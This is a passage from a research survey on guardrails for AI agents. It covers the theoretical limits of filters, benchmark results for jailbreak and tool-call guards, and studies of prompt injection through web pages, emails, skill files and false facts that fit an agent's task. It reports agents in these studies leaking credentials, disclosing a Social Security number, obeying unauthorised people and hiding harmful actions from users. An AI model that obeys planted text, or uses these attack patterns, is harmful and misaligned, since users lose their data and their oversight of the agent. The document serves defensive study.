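A filter that reads the Makefile still has to work out what its instructions will do. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The original theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate it for the actions that programs perform, because a program can do damage without returning a result.

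Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will delete the source folder. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that simulates *P* without letting it affect anything, then deletes the folder if the simulation finishes. The new program deletes the folder exactly when *P* would finish, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

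Amer and colleagues show that if a language model can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists only when an algorithm can decide which texts break the policy. An algorithm can check a text for a list of banned phrases. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it performs a certain harmful action, so any filter that blocks all programs that do must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

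Under the theorem, a cautious filter can still refuse whatever it cannot analyse, as LeanGuard does with general shell commands. A developer can also restrict an agent to programs that are certain to finish within a known number of steps, so that a checker can find out what they do by running them. These restrictions interfere with ordinary work. Build systems call compilers, package managers and project scripts, and a filter that refuses all of these is of little use to a programmer.

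Rice's theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every violation and wrongly blocks harmless outputs as rarely as one likes. The filter allows a sufficiently long list of common harmless outputs and blocks everything else. No algorithm can compile such a list for every case, but even infinitely many possible errors can make up a tiny share of actual traffic.

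Attackers can change the mix of requests by seeking out the filter's errors. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests comes from an attacker, half of those get past the filter, and each one that does causes at least $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is then at least $50 per request across all traffic, however accurate the filter is on ordinary requests.

Another way to avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem is to intercept a program's actions as they happen instead of predicting its behaviour. Amer and colleagues prove that this can work without error if the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop it in time. For example, an operating system that refuses all deletions in the source folder would protect the folder from a destructive Makefile without analysing the Makefile.

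These conditions are hard to meet. The guarantee does not cover a harmful action that nobody listed or a process that the monitor cannot observe. It also does not help if the harm lies in the content of a message or file, because the monitor must then judge the text before allowing the agent to send or save it.

### When the truth lies outside the text

OpenAI compares a well-developed prompt injection to a lie, which applies the identical-input argument to facts about the world. A message announcing a supplier's new bank account is routine if the supplier wrote it and fraudulent if somebody else did, and the wording can be the same in both cases. A filter can check the company's records, or a person can phone the supplier, but reading the message more closely does not show who wrote it. OpenAI says "AI firewalls", which classify material before it reaches the agent, do not usually catch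 fully developed attacks.

The argument assumes that the attacker can imitate an honest writer and that the filter has no independent way to check the facts. Many attackers are less careful, so a filter can still stop crude injections.

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two messages that might influence an agent buying airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A detector trained to find instructions might catch the first message, but the second contains only a claim that an honest seller could also make.

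Schlichtkrull tested 19 language models on 60 invented cases covering charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each case, a research agent had retrieved a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models included the documents 88.6% of the time on average. Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, adding a sentence that refuted the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

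| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.0% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Larger models were not consistently more sceptical. Without help, Llama 3.1 8B included 78.3% of the documents and Llama 3.1 405B included 95.0%. Better models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The large effect of outside evidence is more informative, because it shows that models could often reject a false claim once they had a reason to doubt it.

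Schlichtkrull's test made that evidence unusually easy to use by supplying accurate fact-checks. The best automated fact-checking systems at the time correctly assessed only 60% to 65% of real claims. Attackers can also plant false evidence where such a system will look for it. Reliable evidence may also arrive too late, since fake charity appeals, for example, often follow immediately after a disaster. All 60 documents in the test were misleading, so the test does not measure how many honest documents a more sceptical agent would reject.

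OpenAI mainly responds by limiting what a deceived agent can do. Its engineers look for places where a source is combined with a sink. A source gives an attacker a way to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to an outsider. In ChatGPT, a check called Safe Url is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

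OpenAI compares this approach to the way a company manages customer-service staff. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the company's software limits how much an employee can give away. The limit works even if the employee believes the lie. Fraudulent refunds below the limit still get through, and legitimate refunds above it may be delayed.

### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

A classifier gives identical inputs the same score, or the same distribution of scores if it has a random element, so any threshold blocks harmful and harmless uses of `make clean` equally often. When harmful and harmless inputs overlap only partly, a stricter threshold may be worth the extra false blocks if a missed attack would do serious harm. But if the filter already makes the best use of its input, changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed attacks and false blocks. Reducing both requires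 more information or more computation. Removing some of the agent's permissions limits the damage even when the filter is wrong.

Additional information helps only if it bears on the deciding fact. In *Shall We Approve?*, giving the approver the full dialogue reduced harm but made it block more harmless commands, whereas a record of the command's effects reduced both harm and wrongful blocking. Xu found a similar difference in the test with customers' personal details. Running the same request again with different data for the other customers can help detect a leak, by showing whether the answer changes. Language models that only imagined this second run scored 50.4%, about chance, while models given a real second run and a rule for comparing the answers scored 90.0%.

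Comparing only the detail the customer requested missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Flagging any difference between the two answers caught most of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

More computation helps when a filter has the relevant evidence but not enough time to interpret it. For example, a slower reviewer can follow a Makefile through several scripts that a quick check would ignore. Computation can also produce new evidence, since a trial run can provide information that was not in the command.

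Restricting permissions reduces the need for the filter to be right. If the agent can write only to the `build` folder, the destructive Makefile cannot delete the source code, even when the filter approves the command. A user who does want the agent to delete old source code must grant it extra permission for that task.

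## Tests of content filters on known attacks and on tool calls

The theoretical limits apply when harmful and harmless inputs look alike. Many attacks on language models look unlike ordinary use, and filters can do well against those. Researchers have mostly studied jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

### Filters against published jailbreaks

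In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters on ten published jailbreak methods. They merged five public collections into 417 distinct harmful requests, disguised them with these methods and sent them to several language models. Five of the filters read both the prompt and the model's reply, while GradSafe read only the prompt. An attempt passed if the filter flagged nothing it read.

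The strongest usable filter was o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI with no special training for this task. When the target was GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, no attack method got more than 6% of its attempts past o3. OpenAI's moderation service, a much faster classifier, let through more than 40% of the attempts for some methods.

Checking the reply as well as the prompt helped most against a method that disguises requests as programming tasks. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the moderation service flagged 1% of these prompts but 53% of the replies. For a method that escalates over several turns, it flagged 76% of the inputs but only 17% of the replies. The model often refused, and a refusal contains nothing to flag, so a low rate on replies isn't necessarily a failure.

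Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on the 417 harmful requests without any disguise and on 417 harmless requests about the same topics.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard stopped nearly every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The version tested was an early one with the broad "injection" label that Meta later dropped. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so the other filters would probably block a smaller share of everyday traffic. o3 took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard and cost about one cent per item, or roughly $3 for an agent's turn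 with 300 tool calls.

An attempt that passes the filter may still fail. One method got 27% of its attempts on GPT-4 Turbo past the moderation service, but only 6% of all its attempts produced a harmful reply even without a filter. But the inventors of most of these methods designed them to defeat a model's training, not to get past a separate filter. An attacker who expects a filter could do better, so the results are good evidence about known attacks but much weaker evidence about new ones.

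### Classifiers for a single danger

Anthropic has published unusually strong results for its constitutional classifiers, which look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

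*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three later designs. An exchange classifier reads each reply together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognise. A two-stage system runs a classifier that uses little compute on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes.

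Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
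| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about one query in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, and no tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But its lead over the two-stage system could be due to chance. If both had the same underlying rate of vulnerabilities and attempts were independent, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Experts outside the paid programme did use automated tools and considerable effort to find attacks on the two-stage system that worked on all the questions.

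Even within a narrow subject, some requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The company continued to block some fields, such as virology and toxicology, where legitimate work can also help someone cause harm. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that these classifiers successfully flagged a request to draft a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to identify in such cases, because work on vaccines often uses the same methods.

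### How TraceSafe turns harmless records into harmful ones

The tool definitions, arguments and results in an agent's record are often in JSON, a format that stores data in named and nested fields. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards can find harm in such records before a tool call runs.

They first had five models carry out multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, and kept only the runs in which every call was correct. For each step, they checked whether a particular kind of harm could plausibly occur there. To create a secret-key leak, for example, they looked for a tool that didn't need the key, such as a weather service. A program then edited the record of the run, sometimes with wording from a language model, and cut everything after the harmful step.

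This produced 90 records for each of 12 types of risk. Two types involve prompt injection, three involve leaks of private data, five involve details that the agent invents or that its tool definitions leave unclear, and two involve outdated or misleading tools. Unedited records served as harmless examples.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards in four settings. In two settings, the guard chose between "safe" and "unsafe", once with definitions of the risks and once without. In the other two, it chose "harmless" or a risk from a list, which had four broad categories in one setting and all 12 types in the other.

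The table below gives the percentage of records that each of five guards classified correctly. The first four guards chose between safe and unsafe without definitions. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, had to name the right broad category.

| Type of record | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard 8B | Google Cloud service | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a tool's description | 3 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 58 |
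| Injection in a tool's output | 2 | 4 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Leak of the user's details | 100 | 40 | 98 | 87 | 96 |
| Leak of a secret key | 35 | 0 | 98 | 99 | 80 |
| Leak of internal data | 0 | 0 | 83 | 94 | 48 |
| Ambiguous argument | 2 | 0 | 91 | 40 | 91 |
| Nonexistent tool | 6 | 1 | 92 | 22 | 100 |
| Invented argument value | 0 | 0 | 92 | 17 | 93 |
| Argument nobody asked for | 3 | 0 | 89 | 22 | 98 |
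| Missing data type | 6 | 0 | 87 | 50 | 89 |
| Outdated tool version | 4 | 1 | 96 | 38 | 83 |
| Misleading tool description | 0 | 0 | 71 | 28 | 61 |
| Harmless record | 98 | 99 | 20 | 65 | 84 |

Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of the user's details, probably because privacy is one of its categories, but it missed nearly all the prompt injections. Its scores on the 12 risks average 13.6%, although the paper's summary column lists 19.2%. Qwen3Guard 8B averages 3.9%. Both allowed almost all harmless records because they rarely flagged anything. The Google Cloud service caught an average of 91% of the harmful records but also blocked 80% of the harmless ones.

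A guard that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. No guard scored much above 63% when choosing between safe and unsafe, with or without definitions.

Definitions made a large difference to some guards. With them, Granite Guardian 3.3, a guard model from IBM, caught 85% of injections in tool outputs, up from 9%, but the share of harmless records it allowed fell from 99% to 86%.

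Choosing between categories helped Qwen3-14B even more. When it had to label records safe or unsafe without definitions, it blocked 86% of the harmless ones. With the four broad categories, it flagged 16% of harmless records and still classified 83% of harmful records correctly. Other Qwen3 models also improved greatly, but several models from other families did worse with the categories.

Guards were more accurate on records with 15 or more steps than on those with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because tool definitions take up a smaller share of a long record, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to pick out. They did not test this explanation by lengthening the same record, and the longer tasks may have contained more obvious faults.

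### What the correlations can support

Chen and colleagues also compared each model's score on TraceSafe with its scores on other benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.80 (0.79 in the paper's abstract) with a test of spotting invented details in text based on structured data. It was 0.63 with a coding test and only 0.05 with StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

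Their explanation is that a guard must parse the record before it can classify it. To detect a leaked key, for example, it has to find the value in a nested field, identify it as a key and determine that the tool does not need it. A model that loses track of the fields will miss the leak, even if it reliably classifies leaking keys as harmful.

Developers can reasonably use the correlations to choose which models to try first, but the correlations don't prove that teaching a guard to read JSON would make it better at finding harm. Models that handle structured data well may also be newer or have more training on code, and either could explain the result. To test the cause, researchers could train one model on more structured data, or rewrite the same records in plain prose, and see whether the guards improve.

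The sample is also small. Even if all 20 guards were included and independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.55 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.80, and about −0.40 to 0.48 for a correlation of 0.05. The data therefore don't rule out a moderate relation with jailbreak resistance. Several of the models belong to the same family, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

StrongREJECT tests whether a model produces harmful answers when someone attacks it, not how well it filters content. TraceSafe tests whether the model can find a problem in another agent's record. The low correlation therefore does not directly show that good content filters make poor agent guards.

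### Why a good moderation score does not transfer

In Xin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard caught 96% of undisguised harmful requests. On TraceSafe, a later version, Llama Guard 3, caught only 28% of records on average across the five types of injection and leak. Injections and leaks are security problems by most standards, so the low score cannot be due only to TraceSafe's more unusual categories.

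Part of the difference comes from policy, because the usual categories of harm don't cover unrequested arguments in tool calls. Granite Guardian improved when given definitions, which suggests that some guards can detect a problem once they are told what counts as one. Format also matters, because guards trained mainly on conversations have been exposed to little nested data. The harm also often depends on how several parts of the record relate, as when an agent sends a secret key to a service that did not issue it.

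Training on agents' actions can help. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters reached 84.8% accuracy on individual steps and 83.0% on complete records. But training on agent records may not transfer to a different task. AgentDoG, another agent guard, did better than the model it was built from on complete records but worse on individual steps.

Mozilla.ai found similar problems in an independent test, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* It used two open judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, to check 13,054 records of function calls (tool calls). The checks covered whether each call had enough parameters, suited the request and used an existing tool.

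Mozilla.ai scored the judges with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of target cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. GLIDER scored 0.38. FlowJudge scored 0.09 without examples and 0.50 with three examples in its prompt. FlowJudge was also inconsistent, with chance-corrected agreement between repeated runs of only 0.26 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect. In one case, it gave the same correct call different scores, with contradictory explanations about whether any parameters were missing.

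These calls were faulty, not malicious, and Mozilla.ai points out that neither judge was built for the task. The test therefore checks general reliability with tool calls, which a guard used for security also needs, but it cannot show how often the judges miss attacks.

Mozilla.ai's separate test of prompt-injection detectors shows that detection can depend heavily on the format of the data. A detector named Sentinel found 82% of injections in emails but 2% of those in tables. PIGuard, the most consistent detector, found 96% in emails and 94% in tables. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Those prompts came from a different collection and were not ordinary emails or tables, so the false-positive rate in an office inbox could be quite different.

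### Limits of testing on edited records

Editing records lets researchers know exactly where they introduced a fault, but it does not guarantee that the result is harmful. In one example from TraceSafe, the user originally asked for a document with a particular filename. Chen and colleagues removed the filename from the request but left it in the agent's call, then labelled the record unsafe because the agent now seemed to have invented it. GPT-5 mini classified the record as safe. Many users would agree, since people who request a new document without naming it usually expect the agent to choose a name.

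Another example is harder to defend because the edit marks one optional setting of a file-reading tool as outdated, but the agent's call doesn't use that setting. The benchmark still counts GPT-5 mini's verdict of "safe" as an error. A company could require review of either record, but a guard that allows them has not necessarily missed any harm. Security professionals checked a sample of ten records per category, which reduces the risk of mistakes but doesn't determine which policy is right.

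For the leaks, Chen and colleagues chose clear mismatches between the data and the tool. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out harmful calls that have a plausible purpose. A guard that misses a secret key sent to a weather service would probably do no better if the tool had a possible use for the key. The editing process also excluded basic system commands, such as listing files, so the results are weak evidence about command-line filters.

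Harmful records greatly outnumber harmless ones in TraceSafe, unlike in ordinary use. If Qwen3-14B had the same error rates on 1,000 tool calls, 20 of them harmful, it would correctly classify about 17 of the harmful calls but block about 157 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten of its blocks would prevent harm.

TraceSafe also uses fixed records, so it cannot measure what an agent does after a guard blocks a call. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues tested a guard that gives the agent feedback before an unsafe call runs, and found that it reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. That figure measures the guard and the agent together, including any change the agent made to its plan because of the feedback.

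## Experiments with harmful requests that fit the agent's task

The leaks in TraceSafe clashed with the agent's task, but a harmful step can also look like part of it. To study such steps, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, plant misleading text where the agent will read it, and check what the agent does.

### How an agent chooses its next step

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write the record that the model reads at step *t* as:

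*H*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here *s* is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and *u* is the user's task. The *a* terms are the agent's earlier actions, and the *o* terms are the results its tools returned. Only *s* and *u* come from people the agent should obey, but the model bases its next action on the whole record.

Developers train models to rank these sources. In the original scheme, the instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions override the user's, which override anything a tool returns. Models handle a short ranking much better than a long one. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores above 99% on tests with two levels of authority but 39.5% on conflicts with many levels. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 853 tasks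 with up to 12 levels, and even leading models got only about 40% right.

A model may also follow an instruction because of where it appears. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. In replies that followed one of the instructions, the models mentioned the conflict or hedged at most 3% of the time, so a user would seldom learn of the conflict.

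Even a perfect ranking of instructions only resolves conflicts between them, and a harmful step may not conflict with anything the user said. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel leaves it to work out the steps, such as opening a site, comparing rooms and filling in a form. Some steps have prerequisites, such as logging in, accepting the site's terms or going to a new page for the listings. An agent that ignored every notice about a prerequisite would finish few bookings, so it tends to treat these notices as part of the user's goal. It often has no independent way to check that a prerequisite is real.

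The agent's model also chooses a tool for each step, based on the name, plain-language description and list of arguments that the harness supplies for each tool. The model usually cannot see the tool's code, so a false description can lead it to choose the wrong tool even when its reasoning is otherwise sound.

Tests support OpenAI's warning about broad instructions. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests into three groups. Some named the action and all its details. Others named the action but left the agent to find a detail, such as the amount of a bill, in a file. The rest left the action itself open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard prompt injection succeeded in 87.5% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups.

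### Planted text that leaves the task unchanged

Many filters for prompt injection look for text that tries to replace the user's task with another one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that keep the task but corrupt its result. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99 instead. An agent that believes the buyer still does its assigned job with the correct tool, but refunds too much.

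Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases in which a harmful request fits the agent's task, set in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. For each case, they wrote up to six kinds of false argument for the same harmful outcome. Each argument used a new goal, an invented rule, a threatened consequence, a denial that other actions were possible, a reinterpreted figure or a misstatement of the current facts. They ran 1,343 of these attacks on five models, first without a defence and then with a filter from a system called DRIFT. The filter uses a language model to remove suspect text from tool results.

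| What the planted text misrepresents | Success with no defence | Success with the removal filter |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule to apply | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Attacks that give the agent a false goal are the closest to traditional prompt injections. The filter cut their success by more than four-fifths, but it cut the success of false facts by only about a third. In a closer analysis of two of the models, the filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the false goals but only 26% to 34% of the false facts and reinterpreted figures. A sentence about the size of an authorised refund, for example, looks like the information an agent needs to settle a dispute. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues rewrote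 the attacks to be harder to detect, so it does not depend only on the original wording.

Zhang and colleagues apply Siu and colleagues' source authorisation condition to claims as well as commands. The buyer has no authority to set the refund, so a false claim from the buyer about its size counts as a prompt injection. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer would be the proper source, and a false answer would be misinformation. Every test case states which source should decide. Real users often leave that out, so a deployed agent may have less information for judging whether a source is authorised.

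### Tests on websites and in a working assistant

Several other experiments measured how often agents act on planted text that seems relevant to their work. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested four browser agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They attempted nine kinds of harm, including the theft of files and passwords, using text that resembled helpful guidance, such as a notice that a page was out of date. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of the 20 trials for each combination of harm and model.

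These rates are high partly because Shapira and colleagues sometimes adjusted the wording for a particular model. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. The tests did not include a matched set of attacks unrelated to the task, so they show that relevant-looking text can work but not that it works because it looks relevant.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon. They paired each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 planted messages, making 630 tests per model. Each message urged the agent to click a button or link, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

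| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

GPT-5 performed best on its tasks and had the fewest successful attacks. Llama 4 Maverick also had a low attack rate, but it failed at most tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions either. The form of the lure affected the results, as did its wording. In a matched test on the email site, three models clicked planted buttons in 46% to 66% of runs and planted links in 6% to 9%.

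*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that can read a user's files, write emails and run code. Its 120 cases cover software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and running computer systems. Each case plants harmful material in a web page, an email that seems to come from a colleague, or a skill file (a set of instructions that the agent treats as its operating procedure). The agent does at least 45 turns of ordinary work before it encounters the material. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action in at least two of three runs.

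| Model | Harness | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
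| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

In OpenClaw, every model was most vulnerable to attacks through the source it trusted most. Sonnet 4.6 gave much less weight to web pages than to skill files, whereas GPT-5.1 was vulnerable to attacks through skill files, emails and web pages. The order changed in Nanobot, where email attacks succeeded most often. But the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw are consistent with 24 cases per source rather than the full benchmark's 40, so chance could explain their overall differences from OpenClaw.

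Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action. The benchmark has about 15 cases of each kind, so zero successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 18% for each.

### Additions to existing work and new requests

While writing their cases, Wei and colleagues found that attacks that added something to a document the agent was already preparing succeeded far more often than attacks that required a new action. They give no success rates for this comparison. Their examples also differ in how alarming they are. An extra reference number in a report looks harmless, but most people would be suspicious of a request to send a file of passwords to a private address.

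The main results show the same pattern. With Sonnet 4.6, 65% of attacks got sensitive data into documents the user had asked for, while none got credentials sent to an outsider. For GPT-5.1, the rates were 93% and about 60%. The two harms differ, though, because data in a draft has not yet left the user's machine. An agent could reasonably be more careful about forwarding data than about including it in a draft.

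Korgul and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of fit. In two of their tasks, they changed at most a fifth of each planted message so that it referred to what the agent was doing, such as looking up the details of a meeting. The average attack success rate across the six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food-delivery task, although on the delivery task GPT-5 stayed at zero and DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly. These two tasks were also the most vulnerable, and the tailored messages still asked for the same unrelated click, so the result supports only the narrower claim that mentioning the current task can make an agent more compliant.

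There is stronger evidence that additions get past checks on the agent's actions. Progent is a defence that uses a language model to write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, most attacks called for a separate action, and Progent cut the attacks' success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 7.7%. Against the altered refunds and similar attacks from Zhang and colleagues, it cut the average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The models and tasks differ, but in the second set of tests, logs from two of the models show that Progent blocked only 8 of 116 harmful calls, because the user's task required the same tools and the correct values were not known in advance.

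### Commands, advice and statements of fact

Agents might resist planted commands more than planted suggestions. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira and colleagues noticed that Operator gave fewer warnings and asked for confirmation less often when planted text was phrased as a recommendation rather than a command, but they did not report counts. Wei and colleagues compared three web pages with similar designs and target data. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the two that contained instructions to change a record, although in one case its warning repeated the false value. It accepted the third, which only described a discrepancy, and copied the claim into a report for a senior manager. Because the comparison covered one model and three cases, the difference could be peculiar to those pages.

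Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence, because their attacks pursue the same outcome with different arguments. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted a false goal, it called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for GLM-5. Both models gave such warnings least often for false facts or reinterpreted figures. But attacks that drew fewer warnings did not always succeed more often. With no defence, reinterpreted figures had the lowest success rate of the six kinds of attack, at 12.4%.

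Warnings are a poor measure of safety. In a simple defence called Sandwich, the harness repeats the user's request after every tool result. This cut average attack success from 17.0% to 10.4%, but the models also flagged manipulation less often, and more of them carried on with the task without mentioning the planted text.

The data from Korgul and colleagues also suggest that telling an agent to ignore its instructions is relatively ineffective. They tested each of five manipulation methods in 756 runs. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions succeeded in 110 runs, or 15%, compared with 31% for the best method. The best method added a fixed passage to the message and did not rely on polite advice, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well such advice works.

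### Disguised requests that agents refused

Agents can recognise some disguised harmful requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, chat and the ability to run commands, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. One researcher asked an agent to publish what looked like an official system notice but contained encoded instructions. The agent decoded them, recognised an attempt to extract data from other agents, and refused. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image and more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags.

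In another case, a researcher asked an agent to forge an email's sender address as a test of technical skill. The agent refused, and kept refusing when the researcher called the request a harmless experiment. A third agent declined to alter stored emails directly, even though it had technical access to them.

The model's understanding was useful because a filter that matched only the original wording could have missed the encoded notice. But these requests were recognisably harmful once the agent had worked out what they meant. The agents did worse when the requested action was ordinary in itself. One refused to reveal a person's Social Security number, then disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email thread. Agents also ran file commands for people who had no authority over them, as long as the requests did not seem overtly harmful.

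Even a correct refusal can rest on poor reasoning. Two agents received an email claiming that their owner's chat and email accounts had been stolen. They dismissed it after asking the person using the chat account to confirm their identity, although a thief controlling that account would have given the same answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom they serve and who else their actions affect. They also warn against reading too much into failed attacks, because several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

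### Newer models and persistent attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each harmful action, such as marking an important email as read while sorting an inbox, was related to the agent's task. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

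These rates are far below the 40% to 75% in ClawSafety, but the two tests count different things. Wei and colleagues refined their attacks through many failed versions before measuring their success rate, while the competition counted every attempt, including early drafts. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 13% of those submissions succeeded. Unlike most attackers, participants could also read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

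For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts, so a low success rate offers little protection to an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

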